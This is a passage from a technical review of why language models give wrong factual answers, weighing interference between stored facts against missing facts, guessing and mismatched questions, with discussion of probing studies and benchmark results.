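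A model can thus store a fact and still answer incorrectly because of the surrounding text. PaLM 2-S switched between Belmopan and Punta Gorda when only the sample questions in the prompt changed. A small margin between the two answers would explain this, but nobody has measured it.

### Facts in the subjects' vectors

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, describes a design in which the subject's vector is a superposition of the subject's attributes. Milan's vector would contain the vectors for Italy, the city's language, its mayor and so on, and the MLP would only select the one that fits the relation. In the associative memory, the subject's vector only identifies the subject, and the matrix or MLP supplies the answer.

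Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works with an MLP whose width grows linearly with the number of relations but only logarithmically with the number of subjects. The design needs no fewer weights overall, because the facts are now stored in the table of subject vectors.

Small models learn this solution in training. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the MLP, invented a new set of facts, and computed new subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts, so it had learned a general method of selection rather than the facts themselves.

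In the geometric design, a subject's facts compete mainly with one another. If the vectors have too few dimensions, the attributes for different relations have to share directions, and the MLP can no longer separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on models with 16 relations and too few dimensions. With 48 dimensions, a model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were answers to another question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected if errors were random. Another 2.7% of errors gave the right kind of fact, but about a different subject with a similar vector. When the model was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

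The two designs therefore predict different intrusions. When queried for city B's country, an associative memory with one key per subject returns the country of a similar city, while a geometric memory returns B's language or mayor. The earlier example of "Belmopan" as the capital of Toledo District fits the first pattern, and "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace fits the second.

The contrast is only partial, however. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models whose subject vectors stayed random, which forces the other weights to store the facts. At a similar accuracy, 39% of these models' errors still gave a different fact about the right subject. One likely reason is that two questions about the same subject share part of their query in either design. The experiment also drew the answers to all relations from one pool, whereas in real language the word "country" rules out a mayor as the answer.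 Confusion between facts about the same subject should therefore be most common when the relations have the same type of answer, such as place of birth and place of residence.

Large models may combine the two designs. Most subjects' names span several tokens, so no single entry in a table of token vectors can hold the facts about them. An associative memory in the early layers could look up the attributes that Geva and colleagues found at the last token of a name, and later layers would select among them. A fact could then compete first with facts about subjects that have similar names or meanings, and again with other facts about the same subject.

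### What measurements of large models show

The theorems are about memories that researchers constructed, and the experiments so far have used networks with one or two layers. In larger models, researchers have measured parts of the mechanism separately.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) computed one of these parts, key overlap, for 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer of every model had some overlap, which was close to zero for most pairs of subjects and far above zero for a few. Within each model family, larger models had less overlap.

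The pairs with the highest overlap are hard to interpret. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects are closely related in meaning, but the names in each pair also end alike. GPT-J's first MLP receives each token's vector before attention adds information from the rest of the name, so two names with the same last token would have identical keys in that layer, though their keys could still differ in later layers.

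Hu and colleagues also computed overlap after whitening the keys, and their result depends on that step. They found no tendency toward right angles in the raw keys of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the whitened measure because it determines how far editing one fact alters the model's answer about another. They did not test whether pairs of facts with high overlap lead to more errors on ordinary questions.

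Hidden states in large models also contain the superposed attributes that the geometric design requires. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on facts that a model knew, to predict the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, probes at the best layer ranked the answer's first token above every other token in the vocabulary for 53 to 55% of facts. Always guessing the most common answer would have succeeded for 14 to 18%. The signal was strongest about three quarters of the way through each model, as expected if the layers build up the attributes gradually. These probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in this form. In the small models, by contrast, swapping the attributes in a subject's vector had changed the answers to match.

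The most direct view of competition comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, who mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights. A transformer's final scores are, to a close approximation, a sum of contributions from its MLPs and its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Chughtai and colleagues calculated how much each component added to each candidate answer, and how much of a head's contribution came from the subject's name or from the words for the relation. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

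- Subject heads read the subject's name and raise its attributes, even irrelevant ones. One raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read the words for the relation and raise many answers of the right type, by about the same amounts whoever or whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both, and favour the right answer.
- The MLPs at the last position raise many answers of the right type and do not favour the right one.

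Italy scores highest because both the Colosseum and the word "country" support it, while only the Colosseum supports Rome and only "country" supports Spain. Nichani and colleagues' design for a transformer without an MLP works in the same way. The subject adds one point to each of its attributes, the relation adds one point to each answer that fits it, and only the right answer gets two. Wrong answers therefore receive some support even when the keys for different subjects do not overlap.

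Chughtai and colleagues studied successful recall. They wrote a small set of prompts and kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Their results show that wrong answers receive support during ordinary recall, but not that this support causes a model's errors. They also saw signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Support from the relation is also ambiguous. If the subject adds little, the model will output whichever country the relation heads promote most, and the error will look like an intrusion even if the model has never learned where the subject is. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer goes through such a stage in training when subjects greatly outnumber relations. It first learns which answers fit each relation, so it gives a random capital when asked for the capital of France, and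 it learns to use the subject only later.

The length of this stage depends on the training method. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied a similar model with 64 subjects and 16 relations. Under ordinary gradient descent, the model took about twice as long to learn information about subjects as information about relations, but under an idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, it took about equally long to learn each.

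A large model may still be in this early stage for subjects that its training text rarely mentions.

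## Rival views: missing facts, guessing, and mismatched questions

A model that has never learned which country a town is in will often name the wrong one, even without competing memories. Attributing an error to interference therefore requires considering three other explanations. The model may lack the fact or hold it too weakly to use. It may be guessing, because its training rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. Or it may hold the fact but fail to recall it because the question differs too much from the text it learned the fact from.

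### Facts that are rare in the training text

Language models answer questions more accurately when their training text mentions the subject often. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts, for each question, the training documents that contain both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. Accuracy rose with that count across several question sets, training collections and model sizes, including a model with 176 billion weights. The paper also presents evidence that the relationship is causal, and estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rare facts competitively. Mallen and colleagues (2023) also found that models do poorly on rare facts, and Calderon and colleagues note that researchers usually attribute this to limited capacity.

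Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which only imitates its training text has to make some errors of this kind. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from patterns in the data. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. The share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people just as often, and it has to guess the dates.

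Written out, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for a birthday). $\delta$ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. If $N$ is 100 million and sr is 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. A model can get below 18% by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, which makes $\delta$ larger.

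One of the paper's examples shows how a model can answer when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so the errors don't seem to come from a single competitor.

However, interference also predicts the link between frequency and accuracy, so the link does not count against it. In the two-city example, the layer placed B in France because A's fact had a strength of 3 and B's only 2. If the training text had mentioned B often enough to raise its strength to 3, Italy would have beaten France by 3.0 to 2.4 at the same overlap. To separate the two views, an experiment has to hold the frequency of the target fact constant and vary the number or strength of its competitors. If rarity alone explains the error, changing the competitors should make no difference.

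A model might also err by simply favouring whichever name its training text mentions most often. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with questions about pairs of scientists. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. For a GPT model at its high setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Models presumably know more about famous people, and here that knowledge seems to have outweighed any bias toward the more famous name.

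### Guessing because grading rewards it

After a model has learned to imitate text, its developers train it to act as an assistant, and they could then teach it to decline questions it cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model scores best by always answering. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way.

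They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 3 points on average by answering ($0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$), so it should decline.

Tests of recent models suggest that how often a model guesses is largely separate from how much it knows. The AA-Omniscience benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, subtracts points for wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

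Even a very small model can have a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%, on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis that includes GPT-6 Astra. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

A model needs some internal sign of what it knows in order to decline the right questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction often corresponds to one recognisable property. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-weight models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For all four types, one direction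 was active at the last token of the name almost only for known entities, and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity direction, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity one.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these directions in the chat version of the smaller model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity direction, the model refused almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction, it refused much less often. They also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-entity direction. Across all 100 questions, though, strengthening that direction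 reduced refusals only slightly.

The unknown-entity direction also affects recall by weakening the attention of the heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the last position. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore retrieve less about it, even if the weights hold the fact.

A model can internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still answer questions about people it doesn't know. The attention patterns of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, show this distinction. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,520 of the models' answers about athletes, covering 42 who do not exist and 42 about whom the models knew nothing. The models refused twice and hedged once. We would expect this if training never connected the distinction to refusing.

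A model can recognise the subject of a question and go ahead with an answer even when it lacks the particular fact it needs. The incentive account explains these errors well, but it explains much less about which wrong answer the model will give. A test-taker who has to answer gives the most probable answer, and the rewards for guessing do not explain why PaLM 2-S ranked Belmopan above Punta Gorda under some prompts.

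A penalty for errors would not prevent every intrusion. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 when the right answer was Volvo. If that probability was its confidence, the model should have answered even with a confidence target of 0.75. AA-Omniscience would count such a mistake as a guess, because the benchmark records only the output.

### Facts that the question fails to bring out

The clearest case of a mismatched question is the reversal curse (Berglund and colleagues, 2024). Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?" In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

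An associative memory would behave the same way. Its matrix turns the key for Oasis into the vector for the Boardwalk, but storing that link does not make the matrix turn the key for the Boardwalk into the vector for Oasis. The reverse question therefore fails even when no other stored fact competes with the answer.

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to measure how often models have encoded a fact but fail to recall it when asked. They tested 13 models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. A model passes a task if more than half of its answers are right, not counting those that are only partly right or that the grader could not judge. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either task that includes the original passage, and as knowing the fact if it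 passes all four questions without the passage. Two of these questions follow the direction of the text and two reverse it. In each pair, one question stays close to the original wording and the other uses everyday language. The researchers switched thinking off for the encoding tasks and tested knowledge with thinking both on and off. The table gives results for five of the models as percentages of all facts.

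| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98% of the facts but fail to directly recall some of those they encode, which make up 26 to 34% of all facts. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models mainly encode more facts. The share of facts that fail the encoding test drops from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share that the model encodes but does not know grows. If these definitions are sound, missing facts explain most errors in small models but few in large ones, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

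Results on rare facts seem to support the same conclusion. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models usually store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. On the mismatch view, this is because a rare fact may appear in only one wording and order, while a popular fact appears in so many that almost any question resembles one of them.

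If one counts failures instead, Gemini-3-Pro shows a larger relative gap between rare and popular facts in encoding than in recall. It failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%). Encoding rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points. The three smallest Gemma models encode far fewer facts, and they are also the only models for which the gap in recall is not substantially larger than the gap in encoding. These results would therefore also fit a simpler account, that rare facts may be stored more weakly in the weights and that the encoding tasks need little strength while the open questions need more.

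Reverse questions provide better evidence of a mismatch. GPT-5 answered the direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. When the models chose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

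That inference goes further than the result supports. A list of options that includes "Oasis" gives the model the name that the reverse question leaves out. The model can then check that option using the forward fact, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. It may answer correctly without having stored a link from the club to the band.

Interference could also produce part of the disadvantage. *There's Still Tomorrow*, a film in the benchmark, premiered once, at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many films could have premiered at that festival. The festival therefore has a larger fan than the film, so a question that starts from the festival has more competitors. The researchers added the director's name to the reverse question so that it had only one right answer, but this does not remove the other films from the model's memory. They found the same disadvantage when they compared answers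 of the same type, such as people or places, but that comparison does not control for the number of competitors.

If recall depends on similarity to the training text, as the mismatch view holds, a question that reuses the original phrases should be easier than one in everyday language. Calderon and colleagues tested this in 104 comparisons, covering 13 models with and without thinking and four pairs of question types, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. The comparisons measured overall success, so a model could still fail on different facts under each wording, and a strict correction can hide small effects. But rewording had so little effect that any mismatch that matters must lie mostly in the direction of the question or the surrounding context.

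Thinking helped most where direct recall was poorest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a gap of 2 points between the two directions. With thinking, the models trained to use it recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall without it, but less than 20% of the facts they did not encode.

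In the models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight attempts. More varied answers could have turned up a right one more often, but variety alone would not explain this consistency. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps trained models reach facts they already store. Each question concerns a single fact, so a model should not need a chain of reasoning to answer it.

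### How much the encoding test proves

Part of the difference between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of these six tests, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even though recall was no harder than the test for storage. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. Still, under the full definition, GPT-5 knew only about 65% of the facts it encoded, compared with 82.9% when only the direct questions counted.

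The passage might also let a model infer an answer that is not stored in its weights. The passages have a median length of 100 words. The one about Bobby Paterson gives the band's name, style, home city and founding year, and names three other members with their instruments, then stops just before the bassist's name. A model whose training data mentioned only a few Glasgow bassists of the 1980s might pick him without having learned that he belonged to this band.

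To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues had a language model choose answers that were hard to guess from the passage, and they did not let the tested models think during the encoding tasks. Lucky guesses cannot explain much, because the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required share of right answers rose from over half to over 99%. The passages do not simply give the answers away either, since Gemma3-1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts.

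However, a larger model knows more about the people and places in a passage, so it can infer more from the same words. Some of the improvement with size may therefore reflect better inference. Running the same tasks on invented facts, or on events from after the models' training, would show how often the models succeed without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues report no such control, so 95 to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of what these models store by this test. Researchers can also check separately by probing hidden states in models whose weights are public.

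Even if every encoded fact is in the weights, the model's success with the passage does not show why it failed on the shorter question. A long passage makes up for a weak memory and restores the original context, which would explain the success under the first and third rival views. It also adds specific cues, which favour the right answer over its competitors under the interference view. "Glasgow", "1985" and "Friends Again" fit few bassists other than Paterson. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by adding equally long pieces of the passage to the short question and varying how well the pieces fit the competitors.

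### Wrong answers taken from similar entities

Intrusions alone don't establish interference, because a model that lacks a fact will produce them too. If a town wasn't in its training data, the model's best guess comes from towns with similar names or surroundings. A town whose name resembles those of French cities probably is in France, so a model that generalises well should answer "France", even though this will sometimes be wrong.

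In the two-city example, the layer answers France, which comes from A, whether or not it has learned the fact about B. With B's fact in the matrix, France scores 2.4 and Italy scores 2.0. Without it, France still scores 2.4 and Italy scores 0.

An experimenter cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether the layer holds B's fact, but can find out by weakening A or adding a cue. Cutting A's strength to 2.4 lowers France's score to 1.92. Italy then wins if the layer holds B's fact; if it does not, France still wins, by 1.92 to 0. Adding a cue that fits only B raises Italy's score to 2.6 if the layer holds the fact and leaves it at 0 if it does not.

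Recent models take facts from similar entities even when there is no right answer. One test in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) uses names that differ slightly from those of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified 66% of these altered names with the real figure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95%. For fully invented names, the two models claimed to recognise a specific person only 5% and 20% of the time. If a model then gives the real person's age or country, the answer looks like an intrusion, but the model never had a competing fact about the altered name. Treating a nearly correct name as a typing error may also be sensible.

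### What each view predicts

Several of these views may apply to one error. A model may hold a rare fact weakly, receive a question that fits a competing fact it holds more strongly, and answer anyway because its training discouraged it from declining. Experiments can still separate each one's contribution by changing one condition at a time. In the table, the question and the target fact stay the same except where noted.

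| What the experimenter varies or records | Missing or weak fact | Guessing | Mismatched question | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors, with the target fact equally frequent | No effect on recall | No effect on recall, but fewer lucky guesses if more answers are plausible | No effect if the question resembles the text equally well | More competitors cause more errors, especially if they are similar or strong |
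| Identity of wrong answers | Plausible guesses, including facts about similar entities, which may change from one attempt to the next | Any plausible answer in place of a refusal | Plausible guesses, with no special pull toward one stored fact | The content of a stored competitor, and more often so as that competitor gets stronger |
| Added cues | They narrow the guess or support a weak memory, but cannot restore a missing fact | Little effect on recall, while a stated penalty for errors produces more refusals | They help if they restore the original context or direction | They help if they fit the target better than its competitors, and can otherwise do harm |
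| Recognition | Near chance for a missing fact, apart from inference, and better for a weak one | The model picks an option even when it does not know | Good if the options supply the missing link, whichever wrong options appear | Good if the strongest competitor is not an option, and worse if it is |
| Learning new facts | Old facts suffer only if training weakens or overwrites them, and then need relearning | Training that rewards answers about unknown subjects increases guessing on other subjects too | Old facts stay as they were, and practice with reverse questions helps | Similar old facts become harder to recall, and return when the new competitor weakens |

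## Is the right answer stored when the model answers wrongly?

Interference requires the right answer to be in the model's weights, because a competitor can only block a fact that the model holds. The mismatch view also requires this, but according to the missing-fact view, the answer is absent for most errors. By Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but the test supplies a passage from which a model may infer the answer. Other researchers don't use such passages. Some read the hidden states of models that answer wrongly, and others take questions that a model has just answered correctly and change the prompt until it fails.

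### Ranking answers instead of producing them

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The probes read the hidden state at the answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.85, and the best measure based on the model's output scored 0.75. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 0.83 and 0.79.

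They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. This made little difference on questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got right. It helped much more on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, or gave right and wrong answers about equally often. In some of these groups, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. However, the probe could only choose among answers the model had produced, so sampling alone had already shown that the model could give the right ones.

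In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. Any score computed from the model can rank candidate answers to a question $q$, and the model knows the answer, relative to that score, to the degree

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right-wrong pairs}}$$

The model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. They computed their internal score by applying a linear probe to the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

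The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, it collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the right answer from Wikidata if it was missing. The probe's $K$ was higher than that of every output score for every relation in all three models. It was 40% higher than the best output score's on average, 57% higher for Gemma-2-9B and only 14% higher for Llama-3-8B.

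Asking the model to judge an answer always worked better than the other two output scores, which is why Llama's gap is so small. Some of what the probe detects can therefore also be found by showing the model the right answer and asking whether it is correct.

### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For 9% of all questions, about a sixth of that group, the probe still ranked the added right answer above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also counted only the cases where the right answer had a probability below 1%, which left 7.2% of the questions.

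Luck can explain only part of this. With four wrong candidates, a random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five. But the spouse questions averaged over 200 different wrong candidates each, so a random ranking would almost never put a right answer first.

A more serious worry is that the added answer was the only candidate the model had not generated. The wrong candidates included answers from 1,000 random samples, while the right one came from Wikidata in its standard form. A probe that only favoured tidy, complete names would also rank it highly. Adding wrong names from Wikidata to the candidates would test for this. The Volvo B58 question has a similar weakness, because it contains "Volvo" and only the right candidates repeat that word.

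Another flaw in the design may have made the finding harder to obtain. In training, the probe compared right answers from greedy decoding with wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 2, so it may have learned to favour probable answers. In the 7.2% of cases, the right answer was very improbable, so such a bias would have lowered its rank.

The probe also misses many right answers. For 44% of the questions, at least one sample was right, but picking the sample with the highest probe score gave a right answer for only 24%, compared with 21% for greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers the probe did not rank first were lucky guesses. But the probe may also have failed to detect facts the models do hold, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a fact is missing.

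### Failing on a question just answered correctly

A simpler way to show that a model can produce the right answer is to have it do so first. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) both put three example questions before the real one, then took one greedy answer and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six were right. In *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each passed this test on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches.

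*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* then asked the known questions again with different introductions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another, full of spelling mistakes, described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. *HACK* added everyday requests and instructions to be accurate. With these introductions, the models got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong, and 4 to 12% even when the prompt told them to be truthful. Given such instructions, Llama named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, and Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

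The models were confident in many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by how closely sampled answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* were above this threshold, as were between 9 and 43% of those in *HACK*. Training a model as an assistant made it more confident in its errors. In base Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the assistant version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

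Confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 35% between the child and Bob prompts, compared with 13% for same-sized random sets of its errors. A strong competing answer could produce this pattern by displacing the correct one under both prompts.

Passing the test does not prove that a model holds a fact firmly, or even that it holds the fact at all. A model that guesses "polar bear" because Greenland is in the Arctic may well make the same guess six times. The low temperature also makes answers look more stable than they are. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 70% and a single wrong answer has the other 30%. At a temperature of 0.5 the right answer's probability becomes

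$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.84$$

and all five samples will be right 43% of the time. Some of the "known" facts may therefore be close contests that a small change of prompt can tip.

Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7% of those on questions the model had got wrong all six times. They argue that steering adds no facts, so the corrected answers must come from the weights. The difference supports their sorting, although known questions may have needed a smaller change to the activations to produce the right answer. Most errors of both kinds remained.

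### What a probe may detect instead

The evidence from hidden states depends on what the probes respond to. A trained probe could contain the answers itself. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test facts. They also found that halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 barely changed the probe's performance. A linear probe trained on other facts cannot have learned who makes the Volvo B58, but it may have learned a general cue that often accompanies correct answers.

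One such cue is that the model is recalling something about the subject. Cheang and colleagues identified errors of this kind by blocking attention to the subject's name. If this changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors qualified. Detectors had difficulty distinguishing these errors from correct answers, and they were most common for well-known subjects. Training the model to decline also had limited success. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones, compared with 82% when it was trained and tested on the other errors.

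Orgad and colleagues had seen something similar. Their probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions to which a model gave over ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions where it kept repeating one wrong answer.

Probes that respond to association are a problem for the interference view. A competitor is by definition associated with the cue, so these probes would score it about as highly as the right answer and would be least reliable on the errors that interference should cause.

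The objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, which ranked candidate answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions. If the hidden state showed only that the model was recalling something about the subject, it would affect every candidate's score equally. The probe might still respond to how closely the model associates each candidate with the subject. In that case, a right answer ranked first would have the strongest association, which is itself stored information. That information might not be the fact in question, though, since a model could associate a writer with a novel without representing that she wrote it.

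Probes may also respond to how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that used a different model's hidden states often did just as well, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. When only one of the two was right, probes that used the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics. Difficulty cannot explain how a probe ranks answers to the same question, but this result shows that little of an ordinary detector's success may come from the model's own memory.

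It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting how plausible a statement sounds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. For Qwen3-0.6B, a probe scored 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them. This means much of its success came from how the conclusion sounded by itself. When false conclusions used the same words as true ones but with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

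Visible features of an answer can also account for a probe's accuracy. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a correct answer from four samples for 34 of 39 questions, and a selector that used only surface features did so for 35. The names in *Inside-Out* are short and have fewer such features, but a probe could still favour names of likely authors or manufacturers. Scoring the same candidates with the subject's name removed or replaced would test for this.

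### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in a model's output. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of which called for "no". But it favoured "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the questions by the strength of this preference gave a score of 0.89. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over this output score shrank to 0.008.

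A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. If a model is biased toward calling every answer correct, all the candidates' scores rise equally, and $K$ depends only on their order, which stays the same. Logic puzzles may also differ from factual recall, but the result is still a reason to compare every probe with the best available output score, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Comparing it with the model's answers alone would overstate how much knowledge is hidden.

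In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to remove surface clues. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to tell whether that word was correct. They paired right and wrong answers with each word equally often, so neither answer length nor the added word could predict the label by itself. They trained only on TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Their best probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, a second set of questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about less popular subjects.

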